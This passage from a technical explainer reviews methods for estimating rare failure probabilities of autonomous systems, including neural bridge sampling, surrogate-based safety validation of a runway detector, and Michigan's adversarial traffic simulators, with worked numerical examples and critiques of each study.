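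For example, a scenario might be a single number x with a standard normal distribution under P0. The ball is at x = 1 and receives a random push of 0.5. With a time step of π/8, the push and the pull of P0 alone would move it to 1.12. If β is 0.5 and the score falls by 2 for every unit of x, the gradient adds 0.20 to the push and the ball reaches 1.19. The ball mostly explores in the early stages, when β is small, and the gradient dominates in later stages.

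Hamiltonian motion preserves volume, so a tester who moves scenarios this way does not have to correct the probability estimate for compression. Moving every scenario straight down the gradient, as programs that search for adversarial examples do, would be simpler, but it can compress the space. Sinha and colleagues use the function f(x) = −min(|x₁|, x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables, to show why this fails for estimating probabilities. Gradient descent squeezes a cloud of points onto the two lines x₂ = |x₁|. To recover a probability from the squeezed points, a tester would need to know how much the descent compressed each part of the space, which depends on second derivatives. These take a lot of computation for most simulators, and for this function they are zero almost everywhere and undefined on the two lines.

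The gradient, however, has to pass through the whole simulated loop, including the system under test, so a manufacturer that submits sealed software cannot supply it. Sinha and colleagues also count a simulation with its gradient as one unit of computation, although calculating the gradient usually adds at least as much time as the run itself takes.

### Bridge estimates and warping

The average factor in step 2 is a rough estimate of the ratio Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ that uses only the old population. Bridge sampling uses both the old and new populations. Its estimate is the mean of √w(x) over the old scenarios divided by the mean of 1/√w(x) over the new ones, where w(x) is the factor ρₖ(x)/ρₖ₋₁(x).

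For the five rockets, the mean of √w is 0.52. Suppose the moves produce landings at 12, 13, 14, 14 and 16 metres. The mean of 1/√w over these is 1.43, so the bridge estimate is 0.52/1.43 = 0.36, compared with the rough estimate of 0.30. The method is called a "bridge" because it uses a density halfway between the two distributions, √(ρₖ₋₁ρₖ).

The estimate is accurate only if the two distributions overlap. Sinha and colleagues measure the overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient G, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. For a single ratio, the squared relative error is about (2/N)(1/G² − 1). For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 2 apart, 1/G² is 2.7, so N = 1,000 runs give a relative error of about 6%. If the means are 4 apart, 1/G² is 55 and the error is 33%.

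More stages would increase the overlap but would also take more simulations. The researchers instead train a normalizing flow at each stage to transform that stage's scenarios into a nearly standard normal distribution. The flow is invertible, so it leaves the normalizing constants unchanged, and two populations transformed into nearly the same bell shape overlap almost completely. This transformation, the "neural warping" in the method's name, also helps the Hamiltonian moves, which explore a round distribution more easily than a narrow, twisting one.

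Warping adds little computation. Comparing the warped populations takes two simulations for each scenario at each stage, on top of the eight for the moves, so a problem with ten stages needs 1,000 × (1 + 10 × 10) = 101,000 simulations.

### What the error bound guarantees

Sinha and colleagues prove that the squared relative error of the final estimate is at most about

2KD/N,

where K is the number of stages and D is an upper limit on 1/G² for every pair of neighbouring stages. Since each stage multiplies the probability by about 0.3, K grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. With K = 10, N = 1,000 and D = 2, the bound is 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 20%.

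The proof assumes that N is large and that T is large enough for the Markov chain to mix fully, so that the moved copies are independent draws from the tilted distribution. The researchers chose T = 8 after trying values from 4 to 16. For the warped version, the proof also assumes that training finds the best possible flow, which they acknowledge is hard to guarantee for deep networks.

A tester can estimate G from the same runs and so calculate the expected error without repeating the test. But the overlaps will look adequate even if the population never reached one kind of failure, so the bound does not account for the abrupt failures that splitting could miss on OpenPilot.

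To compare efficiency, the researchers multiply the squared error by the number of simulations. Both the error and the cost of neural bridge sampling grow with log(1/p), so their product grows with log² p. For naive Monte Carlo, the product is about 1/p. The advantage over naive Monte Carlo is thus of order

1/(p log² p).

This formula shows how the advantage grows but not how large it is, because it omits large constants. When p falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, the advantage increases about sevenfold. At p = 10⁻⁵ the formula gives about 750. But with 101,000 runs, naive Monte Carlo has a squared relative error of about 1, while the bound for neural bridge sampling is 0.02D, so the guaranteed advantage is only about 50/D, or 25 if D is 2.

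### Six tests with known answers

The researchers gave naive Monte Carlo, multilevel splitting and bridge sampling without warping the same number of simulations as the full method, between 71,000 and 111,000. They repeated each test ten times. The table gives the mean squared relative error, so a typical estimate is 10% off at 0.01 and 50% off at 0.25. The column of expected errors is 1/(pN), the theoretical value for naive Monte Carlo with N runs.

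| Test | Numbers per scenario | True p | Naive, expected | Naive, observed | Splitting | Bridge, no warping | Neural bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy formula | 2 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 | 1.18 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Rocket, stronger boosters | 100 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Rocket, weaker boosters | 100 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
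| AttentionAgent racer | 24 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.44 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| WorldModel racer | 24 | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

Neural bridge sampling had the smallest error in every test. Splitting's error ranged from twice as large on the weaker rocket to nearly seven times as large on the WorldModel racer.

Ten trials are too few to measure these errors precisely. The observed error of naive Monte Carlo is less than half its expected value on MountainCar and more than twice its expected value on the stronger rocket. On MountainCar, each naive trial contained only 1.6 failures on average and the expected error is 0.62, but the observed error was 0.24 by chance. Splitting had an error of 0.54, so it is fairer to conclude that it did no better than naive Monte Carlo than that it did worse, as Sinha and colleagues conclude. The error of neural bridge sampling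 is still six or seven times smaller than the expected naive error.

The failures on MountainCar occupy a thin, sharply curved region that random moves rarely stay inside. Splitting worked well on the rockets, where 100 numbers describe each scenario, but failed on MountainCar, where only two do, so the shape of the failure region can matter more than the number of dimensions.

### A verified controller with a moving start

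MountainCar is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. It earns 100 points for reaching the top and loses 0.1u² points at each step, where u is the engine power it uses.

Other researchers had formally verified a small neural network, with 337 parameters, that drives this car. They proved that it scores more than 90 points from every starting position between −0.59 and −0.4, as long as the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues kept the network and the positions but gave the car a small random starting velocity, normally distributed with mean zero and variance 10⁻⁴. In 50 million naive runs, the network scored 90 or less in 1.6 out of every 100,000.

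The proof is still correct, but it covers only cars that start at exactly zero velocity. Under the new P0 such a start has probability zero, so the proof applies to none of the scenarios in the test. The controller tolerates a slight roll at the start in nearly all cases, as someone who knew only that it was verified might reasonably have expected, but the proof gives no information about the exceptions or their frequency.

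Failure in this example can be mild, since a car can reach the top and still score 90 or less by using a little too much power. The failure probability also applies only to the chosen velocities, just as the proof applies only to zero velocity.

### Two rockets and a requirement

The rocket test is closer to an engineering decision because it compares two designs. A rocket descends for 20 seconds towards a pad with a radius of 15 metres, following a planned path while booster thrusters correct for gusts of wind. Stronger boosters make the landing safer but reduce the payload. The boosters have 15% of the main engine's thrust in one design and 10% in the other. The failure rate must be below 10⁻⁵.

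Neither design meets the requirement. The true failure rates are 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ for the stronger boosters and 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the weaker ones, ten times higher. Naive Monte Carlo is enough for the weaker design, because it gives about 17 failures in 71,000 runs, where a rocket that just met the requirement would have fewer than one. For the stronger design, 91,000 naive runs contain about two failures on average, and a rocket that meets the requirement could easily fail that often. Neural bridge sampling has a typical error of 10% for this design, so its estimate is more than five standard errors above the limit. An engineer would then know that the pad needs to be larger or the boosters stronger still.

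Sinha and colleagues reduced the collected failures to two dimensions by principal component analysis and found that gusts at high and medium altitude were mainly responsible. The weaker rocket had more failures than the stronger one, but its failures were more alike.

Whether a design meets the fixed limit depends on the wind model. This P0 draws each second's wind independently of the previous second's and makes its strength proportional to height, which the researchers call simplistic. Real gusts can last several seconds. If they push the rocket in the same direction for longer than the simulated gusts do, the true failure rates are probably higher than estimated.

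### Equal averages, unequal failure rates

CarRacing is a simple game in which a program steers a car around a track using only the image on the screen. The game generates a new track each time from 12 checkpoints, each with a random angle and a random distance from the centre. These 24 numbers are the scenario, and the game's rules for sampling them define P0. P0 matches the car's environment exactly because the car only has to drive in the game.

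Sinha and colleagues compared two published racing programs. AttentionAgent steers using a few patches it selects from the image. The WorldModel racer compresses the whole image and uses a network that predicts what will come next. Their average scores over two million games each were nearly the same, at 903 points for AttentionAgent and 899 for the WorldModel racer, with standard deviations of 49 and 46.

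AttentionAgent fails badly, scoring 150 points or less, in about 2.5 games per 100,000, and the WorldModel racer does so in about 0.95. The two million games contain roughly 50 such failures for AttentionAgent and 19 for the WorldModel racer, a gap of more than three standard errors, so the ranking is fairly secure. The reasons for failure also differ. Both struggle when neighbouring checkpoints differ greatly in angle or distance, but AttentionAgent's failures form two separate groups and the WorldModel racer's form only one.

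Sinha and colleagues conclude that their method clearly separates the two programs and that naive Monte Carlo cannot. The errors in the table support this only when the results of repeated tests are averaged. In a single test, the typical error is 48% for AttentionAgent and 35% for the WorldModel racer, so the expected gap between the two estimates is little more than one standard error. Averaging all ten tests, which use about a million games for each program, raises the gap to roughly four standard errors. Naive Monte Carlo with the same number of games would give a gap of about two and a half standard errors.

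The true rates are uncertain, so for the racers the researchers report only how much the estimates vary across the ten tests. This variation would not reveal a kind of failure that all ten tests missed.

The method probably did less well on the racers because their simulator provides no gradients. The game draws an image at every step, and the researchers could not differentiate through the drawing. They instead used the gradient of a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the simulator's output fitted to earlier runs. They refitted it regularly to the latest 1,000 games, which took almost no time compared with games that lasted up to a minute each.

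Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) argue in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that Markov chain methods, including neural bridge sampling and the one used on OpenPilot, generally work only in low dimensions and may need expert knowledge or a differentiable system to do better. The results above are consistent with the point about differentiable systems. Neural bridge sampling was accurate for 100 wind variables when it used the system's own gradients, but much less accurate for 24 track variables when it used a surrogate's gradients.

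Their alternative avoids choosing a whole scenario at once. At each moment of the simulation, a neural network looks at the current state and returns a distribution for the next disturbance, such as the next gust. For a pendulum that a controller tries to keep upright, the network learned to push left when the pendulum leans left and right when it leans right, so it finds both ways of falling. The likelihood ratio of a run is then the product of the ratios at every step:

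w = ∏ d(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ),

where sₜ is the state, xₜ the disturbance, d its ordinary distribution and q the network's. Delecki and colleagues found this more accurate than the baseline methods on four test systems. But small deviations compound over a long run, as they did over the 404 driver weights on the simulated I-80. A relative variance of just 1% at each of 200 independent steps gives 1.01²⁰⁰ − 1, or more than 6, for the whole run.

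### Replacing the simulator with a surrogate

All the estimators described so far need a graded score, because they approach failure through scenarios that are almost failures. Some systems only pass or fail, such as a program that either finds a runway in a camera image or does not. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for these systems that relies much more on the surrogate model.

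Their surrogate is a Gaussian process. It predicts the outcome at an untested point from the outcomes at tested ones, giving more weight to those nearby, and it also reports how uncertain the prediction is. A function called the kernel sets how quickly the influence of a tested point fades with distance. Moss and colleagues use

k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−|x − x′| / ℓ),

with s and ℓ both about 0.9. At a distance of 0.5 the correlation between two points is 58%, and at a distance of 2 it is 11%. Far from all tested points, the prediction returns to its starting value and the uncertainty is at its largest. Because the outcomes here are only pass or fail, the researchers pass the prediction through a logistic curve, which turns it into a probability of failure between 0 and 1.

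In each round the surrogate selects three new points to simulate:

- **Exploration.** One point is where the surrogate is most uncertain, with extra weight for conditions that are common under P0.
- **Boundary refinement.** Another lies where the predicted probability of failure is near one half, on the border between passing and failing.
- **Failure sampling.** The last is drawn from P0 restricted to the region where the surrogate predicts failure. This approximates the ideal sampling distribution for importance sampling.

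For exploration and boundary refinement, the method favors common conditions less with each round, so it eventually covers rare ones too. The researchers then refit the surrogate to all the results and begin the next round.

To check that each kind of point is needed, they tested the method on a problem with two separate square failure regions, using 90 simulations. With all three kinds, the estimated failure probability was off by 3.6%. Failure sampling alone was off by 22% and boundary refinement alone by 94%, because a search that only follows a border it has already found tends to stay at one failure region. Exploration alone was almost as accurate as the combination, with an error of 4.4%, but found far fewer failures.

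If the same conditions can lead to different outcomes, the method weights the outcomes of real simulations by their likelihood ratios. For a deterministic system like the runway detector, the final estimate comes from the surrogate alone. Moss and colleagues lay a grid of 500 × 500 points over the possible conditions, count a point as failing if the surrogate's prediction is at least one half, and add up the probability that P0 assigns to the failing points.

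This makes the estimate very quick to compute, but any error in the surrogate carries over to it. Suppose the grid has only four points, with shares of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 under P0, and the surrogate predicts failure with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.45 and 0.9. Only the last point counts as a failure, so the estimate is 0.01. If the third prediction were 0.55 instead of 0.45, the estimate would be 0.10. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) criticizes surrogate estimates in general because a surrogate that is inaccurate near the failure boundary misclassifies scenarios and biases the result. Boundary refinement reduces this risk for boundaries the search has found, but not for a failure region the search has never entered.

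On three test problems with two variables each and known answers, the method's errors after 999 simulations were 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1%. On one of these problems, naive Monte Carlo found no failures in more than 250,000 runs.

These results may not carry over to larger problems. A grid with 500 points per variable has 250,000 points for two variables and 125 million for three. The time to fit a Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of simulations. Moss and colleagues expect that better sampling distributions could replace the grid, but they demonstrate the method only on problems with one or two variables. The rocket problem has 100 variables and the OpenPilot problem has 426.

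### The runway detector

The detector is a prototype neural network that finds the corners of a runway in images from a camera on the front of an aircraft. An automatic landing system would use it to help work out the aircraft's position. The detector came from Xwing, a company building a self-flying cargo plane. Xwing also funded the research and employed two of the paper's four authors.

Moss and colleagues tested it on artificial images from the flight simulator X-Plane. A scenario is defined by the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. A failure is an image in which the network does not detect the runway. They ran 999 simulations, 571 of which were failures, and estimated a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, or about one image in 170. Naive Monte Carlo would have found about six failures in 999 simulations.

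There is no true value to compare this with. The surrogate's estimate stopped changing after a little over 400 simulations, but that does not show it is right. Because the failure rate is fairly high, about 17,000 naive runs would have been enough to check it, giving the true value to within 10%.

Moss and colleagues chose the distribution over approaches themselves rather than learning it from data. For the angle, they used a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. For the distance, they used the upper half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one nautical mile, cut off at four miles, reasoning that detection matters more as the aircraft gets closer. They kept the weather, time of day, aircraft's roll and airport fixed. They emphasise that the estimate depends largely on these choices and recommend learning the distribution from recorded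 flights.

The estimated failure rate can depend heavily on the distance distribution. Suppose a detector misses the runway whenever it is more than 2.76 nautical miles away and always finds it at shorter distances. Under the chosen distribution, it would fail on 0.58% of images, which happens to equal the published estimate. But an aircraft that approaches at a steady speed from four miles out spends about a third of the time beyond 2.76 miles. Under a P0 based on such an approach, which also looks reasonable, the same detector would fail on about 32% of images.

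### From an estimate to a certificate

Aviation regulators already work with failure probabilities, so they could use an estimate like this. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes where it would fit. Engineers list what each part of an aircraft does, how it could fail and how serious each failure would be, and the seriousness determines the permitted probability. In the paper's illustrative example, a wrong pitch angle is catastrophic and is allowed at most once in a billion approaches. A missed runway is allowed up to once in 10,000, because the detector does not steer the aircraft and conventional systems check its output.

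The usual way of showing that software is reliable does not work for a neural network. The standard for aviation software, DO-178C, requires engineers to trace every requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. A network's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement. Durand and colleagues propose treating the network like hardware. Engineers would define its operating conditions and how common each one is, then measure how often it fails, without examining its internals. They note that the European regulator considers a measured failure probability necessary but not sufficient.

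The prototype's 5.8 × 10⁻³ is a rate per image, while the illustrative limit of 10⁻⁴ is per approach, and an approach contains many images. The first figure is 58 times the second, but the two can't be compared directly. The prototype's rate per approach would be higher than 5.8 × 10⁻³ if one missed image made an approach a failure, but it might be much lower if the landing system could bridge short gaps. The calculation would have to allow for misses that come in groups, since consecutive images show nearly the same angle and distance. To compare the detector with the limit, the researchers would have needed to simulate whole approaches.

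In 2023, Moss and colleagues reported that their method was "currently being used to supplement the FAA certification process" for Xwing's cargo aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had opened a formal certification project for the company in April of that year. In June 2024, Joby Aviation, which develops electric air taxis, announced in *Joby Acquires Xwing Autonomy Division, Looks Ahead to Autonomous Flight* that it had bought the part of Xwing that did this work. According to FlightGlobal, the air taxi that Joby was certifying at the time would carry a qualified pilot.

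In September 2026, a Cessna Caravan cargo aircraft using the system Joby had developed from Xwing's technology flew 3,199 miles across the United States in several stages, without any control input from the pilot on board (Szondy, 2026, *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed*). It flew under an experimental certificate for research and development, and the FAA required the safety pilot (Clubic, *Un avion autonome réalise le tout premier vol transcontinental presque sans pilote*). Joby has announced no date for commercial service. Three years after the runway study, the system still appears to lack the approval that the estimate was meant to support, and no updated failure probability seems to have been published.

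There have not yet been enough flights to replace the estimate. AVweb's *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* reports a total of more than 400 flights and 800 hours, and Xwing had made over 500 automatic landings by the time of the sale. Even if the runway detector had worked on all of 500 landings, this would only show with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 0.6% of landings. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 landings without a failure.

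## The University of Michigan's traffic models: matching recorded crash rates

Police record many of the crashes that human drivers have, so testers can check the rare events in a traffic model by running it with only simulated human drivers and comparing their crash rate with the recorded one. The evidence that the drivers on the simulated I-80 were realistic came from ten-second scenes of ordinary traffic, which contain little information about crashes. Henry Liu's group at the University of Michigan has tried to build simulated traffic that matches real traffic in its crashes as well as its ordinary driving.

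### Traffic built from recorded manoeuvres

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) modelled highway traffic directly from recorded manoeuvres. The recordings came from two University of Michigan projects that had fitted ordinary cars with cameras and other sensors. The researchers kept only highway driving at 20 to 40 metres per second, on dry roads in daylight. This left about 186 million data points and 14,000 lane changes, far more than the I-80 driver model had.

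Every simulated second, each surrounding car draws one of 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to either side, or one of 31 accelerations from −4 to 2 metres per second squared. The chance of each manoeuvre is its frequency in the recordings when a car was in a similar situation, for example following another car at a given speed and distance. All cars choose at once and independently, so the probability of a whole scenario under P0 is a product:

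P0(x) = P(s₀) × ∏ P(uᵢ(k) | s(k)).

Here s₀ is the starting state, s(k) is the state of the traffic at second k, uᵢ(k) is the manoeuvre of car i, and the product runs over all cars and all seconds. Every factor is a recorded frequency, so the likelihood ratios needed for importance sampling are easy to calculate.

The researchers simulated about 20,000 kilometres of this traffic, and its speeds and gaps closely matched the recordings. But these statistics hardly depend on details that matter in an emergency. No simulated car can brake harder than 4 metres per second squared, about half of what a car can manage on a dry road, so the tested car never meets a full emergency stop. Every lane change takes one second, much less than most people need, so cut-ins come with too little warning. The braking limit probably makes the estimated crash rate too low and the sudden lane changes probably make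 it too high, but matching speeds and gaps can't show which error is larger.

### Dangerous moves at selected moments

The tested cars crash so rarely in this traffic that naive Monte Carlo needs tens of millions of runs to estimate their crash rate. Feng and colleagues therefore have the surrounding cars occasionally make dangerous maneuvers near the tested car. They call the result the naturalistic and adversarial driving environment.

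1. For each surrounding car and each manoeuvre open to it, multiply the manoeuvre's recorded frequency by the probability that it would lead to a crash with the tested car. The product is the manoeuvre's criticality.
2. Add up the criticalities for each car and select the car with the highest total. If every total is zero, all cars drive naturally for this second.
3. Draw the selected car's manoeuvre from a mixture. With probability ε, use the recorded frequencies. Otherwise, choose in proportion to criticality.
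4. Record the likelihood ratio of that manoeuvre. The other cars drive naturally, so their ratios are all 1.

A run that ends in a crash is then weighted by the product of its recorded ratios. Suppose the selected car is directly ahead of the tested car and ε is 0.5.

| Manoeuvre of the car ahead | Recorded frequency | Chance of a crash | Criticality | Sampling probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
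| Keeps its speed | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.450 | 2.00 |
| Brakes gently | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 | 0.295 | 0.31 |
| Brakes hard | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.00009 | 0.255 | 0.04 |

Hard braking becomes about 25 times as common, and a crash that follows it counts for about a twenty-fifth as much. Gentle braking is sampled about as often as hard braking because it is naturally nine times as frequent, although only a ninth as dangerous.

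The selective approach also avoids the problem with the 404 driver weights on the simulated I-80, where small changes to many numbers made the likelihood ratios very unequal. The relative variance of a single run is at least exp(D) − 1, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal sampling distribution and the one the tester uses. D grows with the number of manoeuvres drawn from an imperfect substitute distribution. In each 400-metre run, the nearby cars make about 95 manoeuvres, and the method adjusts fewer than two of them on average. If each adjusted manoeuvre added 0.1 to D, the minimum relative variance would be about 13,000 with all 95 adjusted and 0.17 with 1.6 adjusted. The natural manoeuvres also add variance, but little if the adjusted ones largely decide whether there is a crash. Feng and colleagues justify adjusting one car at a time with American statistics for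 2018, in which 91.5% of fatal injuries came from crashes involving one or two vehicles.

The Michigan researchers tested two simple driving programs. One used standard formulas for following cars and changing lanes, and the other learned by reinforcement learning. The first crashed about once in 513,000 miles and the second once in 1.54 million, compared with once in 479,000 miles for American drivers on highways. To get the 90% confidence interval to within 30% of the estimate, naive Monte Carlo needed 43.9 million runs for the first program and 141 million for the second. Simulation with adversarial traffic needed 87,400 and 23,200 runs, about 500 and 6,000 times fewer.

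The size of the saving is uncertain. Averaged over ten repeats, the second program needed between 2,270 and 9,400 runs, depending on ε, which would make the saving 15,000-fold to 62,000-fold. However, a test that stops as soon as its estimated error is small enough can stop too early, before a crash with a large weight occurs, and this may partly explain the largest savings.

The programs and the simulator were simple enough for the researchers to do the naive runs and check their answers. For the second program, the two methods' rates for all five types of crash agreed to within the 30% margin.

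With complete driving software, such a check usually takes too much computation, but without it a weakness in the method could go unnoticed. Step 1 requires the chance of a crash, which depends on how the tested car would react. The tested car is a black box, so Feng and colleagues calculate this chance for a stand-in that drives by the standard formulas. If the tested car fails in situations that the stand-in handles safely, the adversarial traffic does not make those situations more common. If half the second program's crashes were of this kind, a test of 23,200 runs would have about a 0.2% chance of including one of them, so the estimate would almost always be half the true crash rate. It would still be unbiased, because ε keeps every natural manoeuvre possible, but as with splitting, this is little help in a single test.

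### A roundabout learned from its own traffic

In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) compared their simulated traffic with recorded crashes as well as ordinary driving. Their model, NeuralNDE, simulates a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, which they describe as having the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Roadside sensors there record the position and heading of every vehicle 2.5 times a second. The researchers also had crash videos and police reports, and took the recorded mix of crashes from 2016 to 2020.

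NeuralNDE uses a Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the next movements of all vehicles together. A language model splits text into tokens and calculates how each one relates to the others. NeuralNDE treats each vehicle as a token and can handle up to 32. The network takes the last five positions and headings of every vehicle, 0.4 seconds apart, and outputs a normal distribution for each vehicle's next positions. The simulator draws from these distributions, moves every vehicle and repeats these steps for up to an hour of simulated traffic.

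Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty for each predicted number,

ln σ + (μ − a)² / (2σ²),

where a is what the vehicle actually did, μ is the prediction and σ is the predicted uncertainty. If the prediction is off by one metre, the penalty is 0.5 for σ = 1 metre, 47.7 for σ = 0.1 and 2.3 for σ = 10. The network therefore learns to give an honest spread, so that simulated drivers vary about as much as recorded ones. Yan and colleagues also train it against a discriminator, as in the generative adversarial imitation learning behind the I-80 drivers, so that small errors do not build up over time.

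The raw network reproduces ordinary traffic well, but its vehicles crash far too often. A difference of less than a metre can determine whether two cars collide, and the training data contain very few examples of drivers that close to a collision. The network also samples each vehicle's movement separately, so vehicles can respond to each other's past movements but can't coordinate within the same 0.4 seconds, which may add collisions. Yan and colleagues argue that existing simulators based on imitation learning, including adversarial imitation learning, cannot reproduce real crash statistics either.

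### Choosing which crashes to allow

NeuralNDE corrects the crash rate while the simulation runs. Whenever the network predicts positions in which two vehicles would overlap, a component called the conflict critic classifies the coming crash, for example as a rear-end collision or a sideswipe, and accepts it with a fixed probability for that type. If the critic rejects the crash, a second network, the safety mapping network, changes the vehicles' movements to keep them apart. This network learned from a simple physical rule in which two vehicles about to collide repel each other. According to Yan and colleagues, it reduces the error in the crash rate by several orders of magnitude.

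The researchers set the acceptance probabilities in two stages. They start with one probability for all types of crash, run the simulation and correct the probability in proportion to the error:

new probability = old probability × recorded crash rate / simulated crash rate.

They repeat this until the rates agree. Then they adjust the probability for each type:

probability for a type = common probability × recorded share of that type / simulated share.

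Suppose a common probability of 1% gives 3 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, and the recorded rate is 1.2. The next common probability is 0.4%. If rear-end collisions then make up half of the simulated crashes but a quarter of the recorded ones, their probability falls to 0.2%. If angle collisions make up a fifth of the simulated crashes but two fifths of the recorded ones, their probability rises to 0.8%.

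After calibration, about 15,000 hours of simulated traffic contained 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. The close match shows that the calibration worked, but it is not evidence that simulated drivers crash for the same reasons as real drivers. Almost any traffic model that produced enough conflicts of each type could be calibrated to the recorded rate in the same way.

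### Which figures test the model

The other statistics are more informative because the researchers did not adjust the acceptance probabilities to match them.

| Statistic | Role in building NeuralNDE | Source of the real figures |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds, distances and yielding | learned from recordings | recordings of the roundabout |
| Crash rate | calibration target | the same roundabout |
| Types of crash | calibration target | police reports from the same roundabout |
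| Severity of crashes | not a target | police reports from the same roundabout |
| Distances and times in near misses | not separate targets, but learned from recordings | recordings of the roundabout |

NeuralNDE reproduced all of these closely. The match in severity is a test of the model, since the simulated crashes could have been too violent or too gentle, but the test is not fully independent. The type of crash and the usual speeds in the roundabout largely determine how hard two vehicles hit each other, and the model took both from the data.

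The near-miss distances are weaker evidence than their name suggests. Yan and colleagues included all distances below 10 metres, measured between points inside the two vehicles. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are about 4 metres apart, and many cars in a queue are about as close or slightly further apart. Most of these "near misses" are therefore ordinary traffic, which the network already reproduces well.

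Their other measure, post-encroachment time, is more relevant to crash risk. It is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it, so a small value means they only just missed each other. A good match between the simulated and recorded values is the best evidence that the model's dangerous situations are realistic. But both the recordings and the simulation give each vehicle's position only every 0.4 seconds, so it is hard to distinguish a miss by 0.1 seconds from a miss by 0.3.

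The safety mapping network also makes most of its corrections in the closest misses. If the raw network produced crashes at a thousand times the recorded rate, the mapping network would have to prevent about 999 crashes for every one it accepted. In each prevented crash, the last movement would come from the repulsion rule, not from recorded driver behavior.

None of these comparisons shows whether the model can predict crashes at a new site. The researchers retrained the model on recordings from a second roundabout, near Aachen in Germany, and compared only ordinary driving there. They also modeled a small road network that joined a roundabout to a four-way intersection, but the "real" traffic came from another simulator, SUMO, so the experiment showed that NeuralNDE can imitate simulated traffic. A stronger test would be to calibrate the acceptance probabilities at one roundabout and predict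 the crash rate at another, or to calibrate on some years of crash reports and predict the rest.

### From one roundabout to a small town

To test a car on whole trips, the group needed traffic for many kinds of road. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presented an open-source simulator that generates this traffic. It exchanges the positions of all road users with a separate physics simulator, such as CARLA, and with the complete driving system under test. It can therefore put the same traffic around different cars.

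TeraSim adds hazards, which Sun and colleagues call adversities, to ordinary traffic. Each has a condition, a behaviour and a probability. For a rear-end collision, the condition might be that a vehicle is within 20 metres of one ahead that is moving at least 5 metres per second more slowly. The driver behind may then fail to brake, with a probability that the researchers calibrate to crash data. Other adversities include a pedestrian stepping into the road and a construction zone that closes a lane. Sun and colleagues claim that adjusting these probabilities during a test, using a form of reinforcement learning from their earlier work, makes estimating crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

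*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), the group's most recent work, uses TeraSim to assess complete driving systems. For ordinary driving, it uses the manoeuvre distributions of the 2021 highway study and a later refinement. For crashes, it replaces the conflict critic with a model of human error. At each time step, a driver has a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a short time. This single mechanism produces dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations and failures to yield at roundabouts.

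This method has an advantage over accepting and rejecting crashes, because the danger begins with a mistake that people really make and develops over several seconds, giving the other driver time to react. But it covers only some of the mistakes behind real crashes. Liu and colleagues cite a national survey that attributed 41% of crashes to recognition errors, such as not noticing a vehicle, and 33% to decision errors. The method doesn't cover a driver who sees every other car but takes a bend too fast, because that driver hasn't overlooked anyone.

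The probabilities of the different errors are again fitted to crash records. Liu and colleagues first estimate how much each error contributes to each type of crash. They then look for a factor Iᵢ for every error i that brings the simulated frequencies of all crash types k as close as possible to the recorded ones:

minimise Σₖ | Σᵢ Aₖᵢ Iᵢ − Rₖ |, with every Iᵢ between 0.5 and 2.

Rₖ is the recorded frequency of crash type k, and Aₖᵢ is the contribution of error i to crashes of that type. If overlooking the car ahead were the only cause of rear-end crashes, and the simulation produced 0.5 of them per million miles compared with 0.8 in the records, the factor for that error would be 1.6. Crash rates are only roughly proportional to error probabilities, so the researchers adjust the probabilities, rerun the simulation and repeat.

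To speed up the test, they again adjust one surrounding car at critical moments. Their published formula for this is wrong because it multiplies the shares of criticality, which add up to 1, by ε = 3,000, so the resulting probabilities would add up to 3,000. It also leaves out natural driving, so if the software followed it literally, a selected car could never make a harmless manoeuvre and the estimated crash rate would be biased. The formula is probably a misprint, since the accompanying text describes the 2021 mixture. But ε = 3,000 would not work in that mixture either, because ε must lie between 0 and 1. Feng and colleagues used values from 0.1 to 0.5.

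### The Driving Intelligence Test

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. The Driving Intelligence Test is the part of the assessment that estimates a crash rate. It takes place in a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test facility, which has six intersections with traffic lights, three roundabouts and a short stretch of main road.

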